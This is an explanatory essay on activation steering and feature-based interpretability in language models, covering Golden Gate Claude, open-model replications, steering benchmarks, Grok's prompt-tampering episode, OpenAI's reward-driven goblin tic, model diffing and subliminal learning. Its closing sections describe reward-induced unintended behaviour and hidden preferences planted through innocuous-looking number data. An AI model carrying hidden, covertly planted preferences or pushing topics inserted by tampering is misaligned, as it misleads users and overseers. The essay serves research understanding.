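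The paper reports no random-direction control for these clamps. This omission matters less for the bridge than it would for refusals, because a model can start refusing more for many reasons, including damage. Steering along a random direction would be very unlikely to make it talk about one particular bridge. The other rows of the table also serve as an informal control, since equally drastic clamps on other features had quite different effects.

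The code-error feature gives the most complete evidence, because the researchers both raised and lowered it, and the model's behaviour changed accordingly. In a variant of the test with the feature set to −5, they added an extra prompt symbol to mark the start of a new line of code, and the model rewrote the function without the bug. They describe this result as delicate because it depended on the details of the prompt.

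The bridge feature isn't the only one that can make the model mention a bridge. Strengthening the transit feature, which responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges in general (and even to wormholes), had the same effect. Claude's false claims about itself had more than one cause too. Strengthening the bridge feature made it claim to be a bridge, and suppressing the assistant feature made it claim to be a person. So if a model misdescribes itself, we can't tell from that alone whether some concept is too strong or its usual persona is too weak.

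Templeton and colleagues also tested whether they had needed a dictionary. They took seven features that had steered the model successfully and that they could find with one or two example texts, then built ordinary contrast vectors from the same examples, writing opposites where they had none. Two of these vectors steered about as well as the features. The other five, including those for secrecy and code errors, had no useful effect at any strength they tried. The researchers tuned the strengths by hand and judged the answers by eye, and the seven features did not include the bridge. They acknowledge that contrast vectors built from more examples might work as well as features or better.

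### Twenty-four hours in public

TestingCatalog's *Introducing Golden Gate Claude* dates the public demonstration to 23 May, two days after the paper. Visitors to Claude's website could click on a small bridge logo and talk to the steered model. Anthropic kept it online for 24 hours.

When a user asked how to spend $10, Golden Gate Claude recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. When people asked what it imagined it looked like, it usually said it looked like the bridge.

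Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about language models, asked Golden Gate Claude for names for a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", to suit the bird's orange colour and suspension cables. He also asked for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels. The answer had numbered steps, low heat and optional peanuts for crunch, but the steps included wiping away any fog and pouring the chocolate over a "bridge/brick combination" that would stay open to pedestrians. The recipe was useless, but the model could still write fluently and follow the conventions of the task.

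Anthropic's announcement gives neither the steering strength nor the layer. In the paper it refers readers to, all three dictionaries belong to the middle layer, and the bridge experiment set the feature to ten times its maximum activation. The same settings are a natural guess for the demonstration, but Anthropic could easily have chosen a lower strength to keep the chatbot coherent for a day of public use.

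The announcement also gives no rates. It says the steered model mentions the bridge in its replies to "most queries", and Anthropic or amused users picked out the examples. The effect was so blatant that a careful count would hardly change anyone's mind about whether it was real. But we can't use the demo to estimate how often a given strength produces a fixation, or how much the steering harmed the model's other abilities. The demo came with a warning not to expect "reasonable" responses. When Anthropic later tested 29 other features of the same model, it found little loss of general ability at steering factors from −5 to 5. If the units are the same, the paper's setting of 10 is outside that range.

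### Reasoning backwards from the bridge

Golden Gate Claude passes the sufficiency test about as clearly as a model can, because strengthening this one direction produces the fixation. The necessity test doesn't apply directly, because Claude had no fixation of its own to remove. The closest substitute would be to clamp the bridge feature to zero while the model answers a question about the bridge, and see what it still gets right. Templeton and colleagues report no such test for this feature.

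Suppose an unsteered model starts to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in conversations about tax forms. Its bridge feature could be stuck at a high value, but the cause could also be the transit feature, one of the eleven features for San Francisco, or some state at a layer these dictionaries don't cover. The system prompt may also contain a forgotten sentence about the bridge. In that case, the bridge feature would probably be active on that sentence at an ordinary strength, alongside the features that usually accompany it, rather than at ten times its maximum on every token.

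To start telling these possibilities apart, a researcher could record the feature's strength on the tokens just before each stray mention. If it is zero there, the feature is probably not the immediate cause, although the model may still be drawing on earlier tokens through attention. If it is active, she could clamp it to zero throughout the conversation and see whether the mentions stop. The natural fixation would be connected to the one Anthropic made only if they did. Repeating Anthropic's demonstration would not help, because it would produce a bridge-obsessed model whatever caused the original problem.

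Templeton and colleagues came closer to this kind of diagnosis with an odd behaviour that Claude showed without steering. They asked it to forget a word. A transformer can't do this, since the word is still in the text it processes, but Claude claimed it had. The researchers noticed that a feature for inner conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When they clamped it to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget things. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also led to an accurate answer.

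So they had two ways to stop the false claim, but both work by adding something, and neither shows what produced the claim.

Elsewhere in the paper they do remove features, although from a correct answer and not a strange one. The prompt was an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Claude completes it with "Sacramento", and its most likely wrong answer is "Albany". With hundreds of features active on each token, the researchers first needed a quick way to estimate which ones mattered. They used attribution:

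$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot \nabla_x\left(\ell_{\text{Sacramento}} - \ell_{\text{Albany}}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the score the model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how much the lead of "Sacramento" over "Albany" would change if the activation moved slightly, and multiplying it by $d_i$ keeps only the change along feature $i$. If a small step along the feature raises the lead at a rate of 0.2 per unit, and the feature has a strength of 3, its attribution is 0.6. Switching the feature off would therefore reduce the lead by an estimated 0.6, assuming the effect stays proportional all the way down to zero. To check the estimates, the researchers clamped each feature to zero, one token position at a time, and ran the model again.

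The five features with the largest effects were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, his team. These are the steps one would want in the reasoning. But the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature the 97th. The ten features with the largest effects included three of the ten most active features and eight of the ten with the highest attributions. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation with the measured effect was 0.81 for attribution and 0.12 for activity. The researchers acknowledge that the example is somewhat cherry-picked and that the method gave less clear results on some other prompts.

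The most active feature in Golden Gate Claude caused the fixation only because the researchers had made it do so, so someone investigating another model's fixation can't assume that the most active feature is the cause.

The dictionary may also lack the relevant feature. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Coverage depends on how often a concept comes up. The researchers estimate that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens is likely to get its own feature only in a dictionary with about a billion working features. The Golden Gate Bridge is famous enough to have one among 12 million, but if a model were fixated on an obscure village, there might be no matching feature to clamp.

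## Repeating the demonstration on open models, and how reliable steering is

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the bridge experiment exactly, because the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet aren't public. Other researchers have tried similar experiments on open models, with less impressive results. The weaker results matter for diagnosis because someone investigating a strange behaviour has to work with whichever concept is involved, and can't pick a feature that works well as someone building a demonstration can.

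### The Eiffel Tower in Llama

In a 2025 open replication, researchers tried to give Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small 32-layer model, a fixation on the Eiffel Tower. They searched the feature labels on Neuronpedia and found 19 features, spread over seven layers, that clearly referred to the tower. They rejected features for Paris, for towers in general and for fragments such as "iff". They started with the only clear candidate at layer 15, whose highest recorded activation was 4.77.

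Finding a strength that worked was harder. When they added the feature's direction at strength 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure. At 11, it produced gibberish. But when they asked for business ideas, the answer didn't mention the tower at 8 and did at 11. Anthropic set its bridge feature to ten times the feature's maximum, which would be about 48 here, but anything above 20 almost always broke this model. The builders couldn't explain why Claude still worked at a much higher setting. Perhaps a feature's maximum is a poor unit of strength, since it may be a small fraction of an activation's length in one dictionary and a large fraction in another.

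To choose a strength systematically, they borrowed a scoring method that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods. Another language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the tower therefore scores 0, whereas its ordinary average would be 1.33.

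The best strength was about half the typical length of an activation at layer 15, or roughly twice the feature's natural maximum. The model behaved normally at much lower strengths and repeated the letter E at much higher ones. At the best setting, answers to 400 instructions averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The average overall score was only 0.44. Since the lowest possible overall score above 0 is 1, at least 56% of the answers must have scored 0 on at least one of the three criteria. An unsteered model with a system prompt telling it to mention the tower averaged 1.67.

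Clamping the feature worked better than adding its direction, because the model mentioned the tower more often and its answers were no less fluent. Earlier tests on Google's Gemma models had found the opposite, so the advantage may depend on the model or the concept. The builders suggest that Llama may have other features that suppress mentions of the tower once it has come up, and that clamping overrides them, but they did not test this.

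The builders also steered two features at once, and then eight, at several layers, but the gain was marginal. This is weak evidence against Templeton and colleagues' suspicion that they needed extreme strengths because they changed only one feature at a time. But the builders combined only features for the tower itself. They excluded features for related things, such as its city, which a real mention of a landmark also activates. Their scores were also noisy enough that the search may have missed a better combination.

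A developer who wants a tower-obsessed chatbot can keep adjusting the strength until it works, or write a system prompt. For someone testing an explanation, the narrow range of effective strengths makes failures hard to interpret. A feature that has no effect at strength 8 on one prompt may still produce the behaviour at 11, so a negative result is convincing only if it holds across several strengths and prompts.

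### Labels that don't match what a feature does

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested Templeton and colleagues' claims on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used a published set of 32 dictionaries, one per layer, each with about 32,000 features. Another language model had written the feature labels.

The basic results replicated. A layer-18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose as sentences became more relevant to coffee. The unsteered model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but chose coffee when the coffee feature was strengthened. Steering worked best on features in the middle layers. Steering early layers tended to make the output chaotic, and steering late layers had little effect.

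Other features matched their labels less closely. One at layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues steered against this feature and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". A feature labelled as being about Morocco also responded to "morsel" and "morals". Another, supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, responded to mentions of a camera's exposure setting.

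The coffin result shows that a causal test can fail to expose a wrong label. Suppose a researcher noticed that this feature was active before the model wrote "coffin", steered against it and saw the word disappear. She would have found something that affects the model's choice of word, but if she trusted the label, she would conclude that a representation of coffee was making the model write about coffins. Checking whether "casket" also disappeared would have exposed the mistake, because the feature tracks spelling rather than meaning.

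The labels were also a poor guide to the differences between similar features. Layer 18 had five features with labels about coffee, including one for café culture and one for drinks such as wine and coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten words or phrases to suit each label and measured how strongly all five features responded. The feature with the matching label responded more strongly than the other four on only two of the five lists. The feature for drinks was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison".

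Small changes in steering strength sometimes had odd effects. Given the opening "My favorite sport is", the unsteered model named baseball. With a tennis feature added, it named soccer at strength 1 and tennis at strength 2. This is weaker evidence than the coffin example, because each result is a single 70-token continuation with a fixed random seed, and any small disturbance might turn baseball into soccer. Steering with a random direction of the same length would have shown whether the switch to soccer depended on the tennis feature.

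Ronge and colleagues chose their examples, so we can't use them to estimate what share of features have misleading labels. They argue that a few easily found failures are enough to worry anyone who wants to use steering for safety, and that researchers should prioritize reliably predicting and controlling a model's output over interpreting its internals. They compare this to approving a drug on evidence of its effects without knowing every pathway it acts on. This advice is reasonable if the goal is control. But explaining why a model behaved strangely requires knowing what happened inside it, and a misleading label makes the explanation wrong even if the intervention works every time.

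### Effects on other topics

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) had already found differences between features' labels and the effects of steering them. It covered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views. The researchers steered each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20 while the model answered multiple-choice questions, and sampled ten answers to each question. They measured general ability with MMLU and with PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. Accuracy fell sharply outside the safe range mentioned earlier, −5 to 5, which was the same for all 29 features.

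Ronge and colleagues object that a feature might leave accuracy intact because it does very little. The other tests rule this out for at least some features. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Steering with a feature for neutrality and impartiality lowered bias scores in all nine categories of BBQ, a standard test of social bias.

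But the effects often spread to other topics. A feature active on discussions of gender bias raised the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration itself. Anthropic concluded that the texts that activate a feature don't reliably predict how it will affect the output.

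A developer can respond to such side effects by testing more widely before releasing a steered model. Side effects can also mislead a researcher who uses steering to diagnose a model's behaviour. Suppose a model began to give harsher answers about immigration, and a researcher looked for the cause by strengthening each candidate feature and choosing the one with the largest effect. She would choose the anti-abortion feature. That feature does not appear to be active on texts about immigration, so she could have ruled it out by measuring its natural activity first.

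### Five hundred concepts at once

A demonstration with one concept can't show how often steering works. Wu and colleagues therefore took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for two small Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and tried to steer towards all of them. For each concept, they had a language model write 72 answers that included it, and used 72 ordinary answers from the Gemma model as a contrast. They then steered each model while it answered ten everyday instructions. They used five of these to choose the steering strength for each concept and the other five to score the result.

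They also measured how well each method detected the concept in a text. They report this as the probability that the method scores a text containing the concept higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over both models and two layers in each.

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
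| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between mean activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting won easily, and by more on the larger model. Dictionary features did badly, averaging 0.165, which means that at most about one answer in six scored above 0 on all three criteria.

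Wu and colleagues blame this partly on the labels, many of which described particular words and missed more abstract concepts. But choosing features with labelled examples instead did not improve steering at all, even though it raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. Linear probes detected concepts almost perfectly but steered even worse than these features. Across hundreds of concepts, then, a direction could detect a concept well and still steer poorly. A researcher who finds that a probe predicts a strange behaviour has therefore learned very little about whether the probe's direction can cause it.

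The detection scores also need some caution, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so much of the task needed no access to the model's internals. One language model wrote all the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote the ordinary ones, so differences in style could also help detection. The mean-difference vector would include those differences too.

These results are a good reason to use a prompt rather than steering to control a model. They are weaker evidence against steering as an experiment, because a prompt that makes a model talk about bridges doesn't isolate an internal state. But the low scores mean that most features steer poorly even towards their own label, so a sufficiency test that fails to produce a behaviour is only weak evidence that the concept wasn't involved.

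### The reply on behalf of dictionaries

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that dictionaries did badly on AxBench because of how researchers selected and labelled the features. They relabelled features of the larger Gemma model using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and predicted a tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They scored each match between a feature and a tag with a modified F1 score:

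$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$ is the number of posts where the feature correctly predicts the tag, $FP$ is the number where it predicts the tag wrongly, and $FN$ is the number of tagged posts it misses. $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a parameter, set here to 0.001. Suppose 50 posts out of 5,000 have the tag "baseball", and a feature picks out 40 of them along with 5 others. The ordinary score, with $w = 1$, is 0.84. With the modified formula, $w$ is about 10, so the 5 false positives count as about 50 and the score drops to 0.57. The method therefore favours features that are rarely active on posts without the tag.

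Jørgensen and Hansen dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, filtered out features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They then clamped each feature at a strength chosen for that feature. They describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing one for each concept. On several forums, the features scored close to LoRA's result on AxBench, which was about 0.6 for this model. When they clamped a feature for alcohol, one answer correctly gave the French for "good evening" and then advised the reader to drink responsibly.

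Even by the reply's account, the features still did worse than prompting. Dictionaries were attractive partly because they could suggest concepts nobody had thought to look for, and the method loses some of that advantage because it needs labelled texts. It also selects the best matches, so the result doesn't apply to a typical feature. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features, using their Neuronpedia labels, they got scores about as poor as those on AxBench. They also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same family of dictionaries that Ronge and colleagues used.

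This result is more encouraging for explanation than for control. When Jørgensen and Hansen dropped the filter for effects on the output and selected features only by how well their activity matched the tags, steering got only a little worse. So in this selected group, steering with a feature that reliably tracked a topic could usually produce that topic too. This seems to conflict with AxBench, where labelled examples didn't help. A likely reason is that AxBench required a feature for every concept on its list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could leave out concepts with no good match. A researcher trying to explain a particular behaviour faces the same constraint as AxBench, because she can't drop a concept that the dictionary represents badly.

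### Why the same vector helps on one prompt and backfires on another

Similarly, a contrast vector that works on average may do nothing for some inputs and push others the wrong way, a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that Braun takes up. Tan and colleagues also found that some behaviours were hardly steerable at all. Their vectors often still worked when the prompts changed, but for several concepts even reasonable changes to the prompts made them unreliable.

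An average can hide prompts on which steering has the opposite effect. If a vector raises the probability of a behaviour by 20 percentage points on 80 prompts and lowers it by 20 points on 20 others, the average effect is still a rise of 12 points. Someone who only wants the behaviour to become more common might accept that. But if the odd answer that needs explaining came from one of the 20 prompts, the average is misleading, because the vector makes the behaviour less likely on that prompt.

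Braun examined the activations used to build a steering vector for signs that the vector would be unreliable. He studied Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about assistants' behaviour and personality, and found two predictors of how reliably a vector steers.

The first predictor is how well the contrast pairs agree in direction. We can measure this by taking the difference between the two activations in each pair and computing its cosine similarity to the final vector. The two pairs in the earlier toy example had differences of (1, 0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0.4, 1), which average to (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their similarities to the average are 0.68 and 0.71. If both differences had pointed in the same direction, both values would be 1. Low values mean that the average combines differences that have little in common.

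The second predictor is how well the vector separates the two groups. In the toy example, the activations with the behaviour extend 2.8 and 1.4 along the vector, and those without it extend 1.84 and 0.36. The averages differ by 1, but the groups overlap, since 1.84 is greater than 1.4. Adding 1 to every activation therefore has no consistent meaning, because it moves some from one group's usual range into the other's and moves others to where neither group is usually found.

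Braun suggests that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. For instance, a model might represent agreeing with a user's politics differently from agreeing with a user's arithmetic, so one vector for "agreement" would fall somewhere between the two.

Researchers can calculate both predictors before steering anything, and use them as a quick check on whether a proposed cause is one cause rather than several. The evidence comes from one older model and multiple-choice questions, and we can't infer from a correlation across 36 datasets whether steering will work on a particular prompt.

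Braun also built vectors for the same behaviours from seven different styles of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered the model about equally well. Any of them will therefore do for controlling the model, but successful steering doesn't show that a researcher has found *the* direction the model uses.

### States that no text would produce

Strong steering can put a model in a state it would never enter by itself. Anthropic acknowledges that adding a feature may create internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features a kind of controlled damage. They think this makes steering less useful in products, but they still regard successful steering as confirming a feature's label.

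That confidence seems too high. A direction can pass several tests because of a pathway that ordinary text never uses. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first rises whenever a text mentions bridges, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every ordinary text, but a positive value would cause a later layer to make the model write about bridges. Take the direction $d = (0.71, 0.71)$. A text about bridges gives (2, 0), which has a projection of about 1.4 onto $d$, while other texts give (0, 0), so the direction detects bridges perfectly. Adding $1.4d$ to (0, 0) gives (1, 1), and the model starts writing about bridges because the second number is now positive.

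The push in this example is no stronger than the natural value along $d$. Keeping the steering strength within its natural range is sensible and rules out the crudest version of the problem, but it doesn't guarantee a natural state. A random-direction control would probably miss the error too, because in a real model with thousands of dimensions, a random direction would contain very little of the second number.

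Removing the direction $d$ may expose a misleading steering result. Projecting $d$ out of (2, 0) gives (1, −1). If the later layer ignores negative numbers, the model keeps talking about bridges for whatever reason it did before, and the necessity test correctly fails. If the layer also responds to negative numbers, removing $d$ could change the behaviour and mislead the researcher again.

Anthropic lists some gentler methods it had not tried, such as rescaling only the features that are already active, or changing a feature only when a second feature is active. Both should keep the model closer to its normal states. But rescaling leaves an inactive feature at zero, so it can't test whether adding an absent concept would produce a behaviour. Researchers can also replace an activation with one recorded on a different text. In the example, an activation from another text always has 0 as its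 second number, so the unused pathway stays inactive. The replacement may still be unusual in its new context, and swapping it in changes everything that differs between the two texts, so the texts have to be closely matched.

This is a serious objection to using sufficiency tests to explain a model's behaviour, so those tests need the support of the other checks. It doesn't matter much to a developer who wants a certain behaviour and gets it without side effects.

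### Learned features or single neurons

These problems have led some researchers to ask whether dictionaries are needed. Anthropic argued for them in 2023 by saying that they reveal features "effectively invisible in the neuron basis", a phrase Ronge and colleagues quote. Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), whom Jørgensen and Hansen cite, found that dictionary features come closer than neurons to representing one concept each.

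The opposing case, which gained ground in 2026, starts from the design of the MLPs in current models. In many of them, the output of an MLP is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_j a_j(h)\, w_j$$

where $a_j(h)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ is the fixed direction it adds to the residual stream. This has the same form as an autoencoder's decoder. Each neuron also has a gate, a second calculation that can bring its activation close to zero. On this view the model already contains something like a dictionary, and a separate one adds expense and error.

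Neurons have two advantages over dictionary features for explanation. The sum above is exact, so it has no error term where part of a concept might remain after a removal test. Neurons are also part of the trained model, whereas a dictionary depends on its own training. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2026 result that dictionaries trained on the same data learn different features, so two researchers with different dictionaries could name different causes for the same behaviour. Unlike the individual numbers in the residual stream, MLP neurons have a special role in the computation, because the nonlinear step acts on each one separately.

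But neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which is why researchers built dictionaries. Wu, Zhao and Chen's single-neuron clamps failed, which counts against relying on one neuron at a time, but a small group of neurons might still explain a behaviour as well as a learned feature. Researchers have also tried using small groups of neurons to audit fine-tuned models. Neurons also don't cover what attention adds to the residual stream. Like features, they need labels, so a neuron labelled "coffee" could also turn out to respond to coffins.

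## Models that fixate on a topic without being steered

Models have also developed fixations that nobody intended. These can look much like Golden Gate Claude, with one topic turning up in answers to unrelated questions. In two well-known cases, xAI blamed an edited system prompt and OpenAI blamed a reward it had used in training.

### Grok and South Africa

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then talked at length about attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

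xAI's explanation was that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI reversed the change and said that it had bypassed the company's usual review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). When a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the subject, it replied that its creators had instructed it to address it, Space Daily reported. That fits xAI's account, since a model processes its system prompt along with the question, but models also make up reasons for what they do.

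The sudden start and end fit an edited prompt, but switching to a different version of the model could produce the same pattern. xAI could distinguish between these causes by running the same questions with the old prompt and the new one.

Steering would have been a poor first step. An instruction about South Africa would presumably activate features for South Africa, and suppressing those features might well have stopped the monologues. The researcher would then have shown that the features were necessary for the behaviour, and so found a real internal cause, without learning that somebody had edited the prompt.

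### OpenAI's goblins

The goblins took much longer to explain. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors. The report doesn't give the starting rates, so "goblin" may still have been rare after the increase. OpenAI was not especially worried at the time.

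The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that it was concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so goblins were about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

That figure doesn't show why. The system prompt for Nerdy included a request for "playful use of language", which could explain some of the goblins even if nothing unusual happened in training. People who pick a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

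OpenAI suspected that the cause was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The company used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers from this stage that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the answers containing these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets, while a reward unaffected by the words should do so in about half. Users' interest in fantasy games can't explain the gap, because the compared answers came from the same task.

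The comparison doesn't show whether goblins themselves raised the score, because an answer that mentions one is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was for playfulness. Replacing the goblin with a duller noun and scoring the answer again would test this, but OpenAI reports no such test, nor the size of the advantage. This matters less for explaining why goblins spread, because training on that reward would make them more common even if they only appeared alongside jokes.

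The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it didn't yet explain goblins in other conversations. OpenAI tracked mentions over the course of training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. It describes a loop with five steps:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a particular tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the answers that the model generates during training.
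4. Some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate the answers it is given.
5. The model produces the tic even more readily.

There is direct evidence for the fourth step, since the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. The search also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

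Later events support this account. Goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, so its prompt had been contributing. GPT-5.5 never had the personality but showed another increase over GPT-5.4, which the prompt couldn't have caused.

OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so for that model it used an instruction in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the query. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the instruction, for users who want the goblin references back. The account gives no goblin counts for a model trained after the reward and the creature data were removed, which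 would be the best test of whether they were the cause.

All of this evidence comes from word counts in traffic, comparisons of rewards and searches of training data. OpenAI found a convincing cause with these methods and reports no study of features.

The account leaves open whether the model mentioned goblins in ordinary conversations because the whole Nerdy personality had become slightly active everywhere, or because it had acquired a separate habit of mentioning creatures. A study of features could still have tested this. A researcher could build a contrast vector from activations with and without the Nerdy prompt, then project it out in conversations that don't use the prompt. If the goblins disappeared, that would favour the first explanation. If they disappeared only when she instead removed a direction for whimsical creatures, that would favour the second. The right repair depends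 on the answer, because filtering out creature words does little about a personality that also shows itself in other ways.

No such study could have found the reward, because a reward signal is a program that scores answers during training and isn't part of the finished model. At best, tracking the creature direction across saved versions of the model would have shown when it began to matter, and so which rewards to look at first.

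### Comparing a model with its earlier version

OpenAI started from a word that people had noticed. It would be useful to find fixations that nobody has noticed yet, by looking for what training changed inside the model. Anthropic compares this approach, called model diffing, to the tools that show programmers which 50 lines have changed in a million-line program.

A simple version comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran a model and its fine-tuned version on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, for each of the first five token positions $j$, they subtracted one activation from the other and averaged:

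$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left[h^{\mathrm{new}}_j(x) - h^{\mathrm{old}}_j(x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a text and $N$ is the number of texts. This is like averaging over contrast pairs, except that each pair runs the same text through two different models, so averaging leaves whatever fine-tuning added to the activations on every text.

They then steered the fine-tuned model with the difference while it answered 20 ordinary requests, using the largest strength that left the answers coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model that had learned a preference for cats offered "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving", and a model trained on risky financial advice wrote "Triple the risk to make returns?" They also inserted the difference into a prompt that makes a model repeat a token, to see which tokens it would produce. For the cat model, the ten most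 likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

To check that they weren't reading too much into such outputs, Minder and colleagues gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. GPT-5 could also ask the two models five questions. It identified the broad purpose for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models, compared with 39% when it had no activation differences, even with 50 questions. The grading was lenient, since a 2 out of 5 counted as success and often required only the general topic. But GPT-5's answers scored at least a 4 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% without the differences.

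The study includes a removal test as well. If $d$ is the difference scaled to length 1, the edit is

$$\tilde h = h^{\mathrm{new}} - (h^{\mathrm{new}} \cdot d)\,d + (h^{\mathrm{old}} \cdot d)\,d$$

If the new model's activation extends 3 along $d$ and the old model's extends 0.6 on the same token, the edit changes the 3 to 0.6. Projecting out $d$ would change it to 0, which might be unusual for both models. After the edit, the three models trained on false facts predicted their own training texts less well, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary web text. This suggests that the difference was a kind of overfitting, in which the models learned to represent one subject all the time because every training example was about it.

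As a control, Minder and colleagues repeated the edit with 64 differences between pairs of activations taken from random places in chats. These edits had almost no effect. They chose these differences over random directions, which may do little simply because the later layers don't respond to them. The test only measures how well a model predicts text, so it doesn't show that an odd behaviour stops.

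The main reservation about the method is that the training was artificially narrow. When Minder and colleagues added one ordinary web text for every ten training texts, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. Some models also learned the false facts less well, which partly explains the weaker traces. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

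The goblin reward was one of many signals in a very broad training process, so subtracting GPT-5's activations from those of GPT-5.1 would probably not have produced text about goblins. OpenAI might have gotten better results by comparing versions saved just before and after the personality training.

### Preferences planted through numbers

The cat-loving model's fine-tuning data contained only number sequences, which another copy of the same model had written while it had a preference for cats. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers, a filter removes anything related to the trait, and a "student" trained on the numbers comes to prefer owls. The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same model.

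The mechanism involves steering vectors. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied it in two open models, from the Qwen and Gemma families. They computed a teacher vector, the average change in activations caused by an instruction such as "You love cats", and a student vector, the average change caused by fine-tuning. The two vectors became steadily more aligned during training. For students trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference, the similarity stayed at about 0.1.

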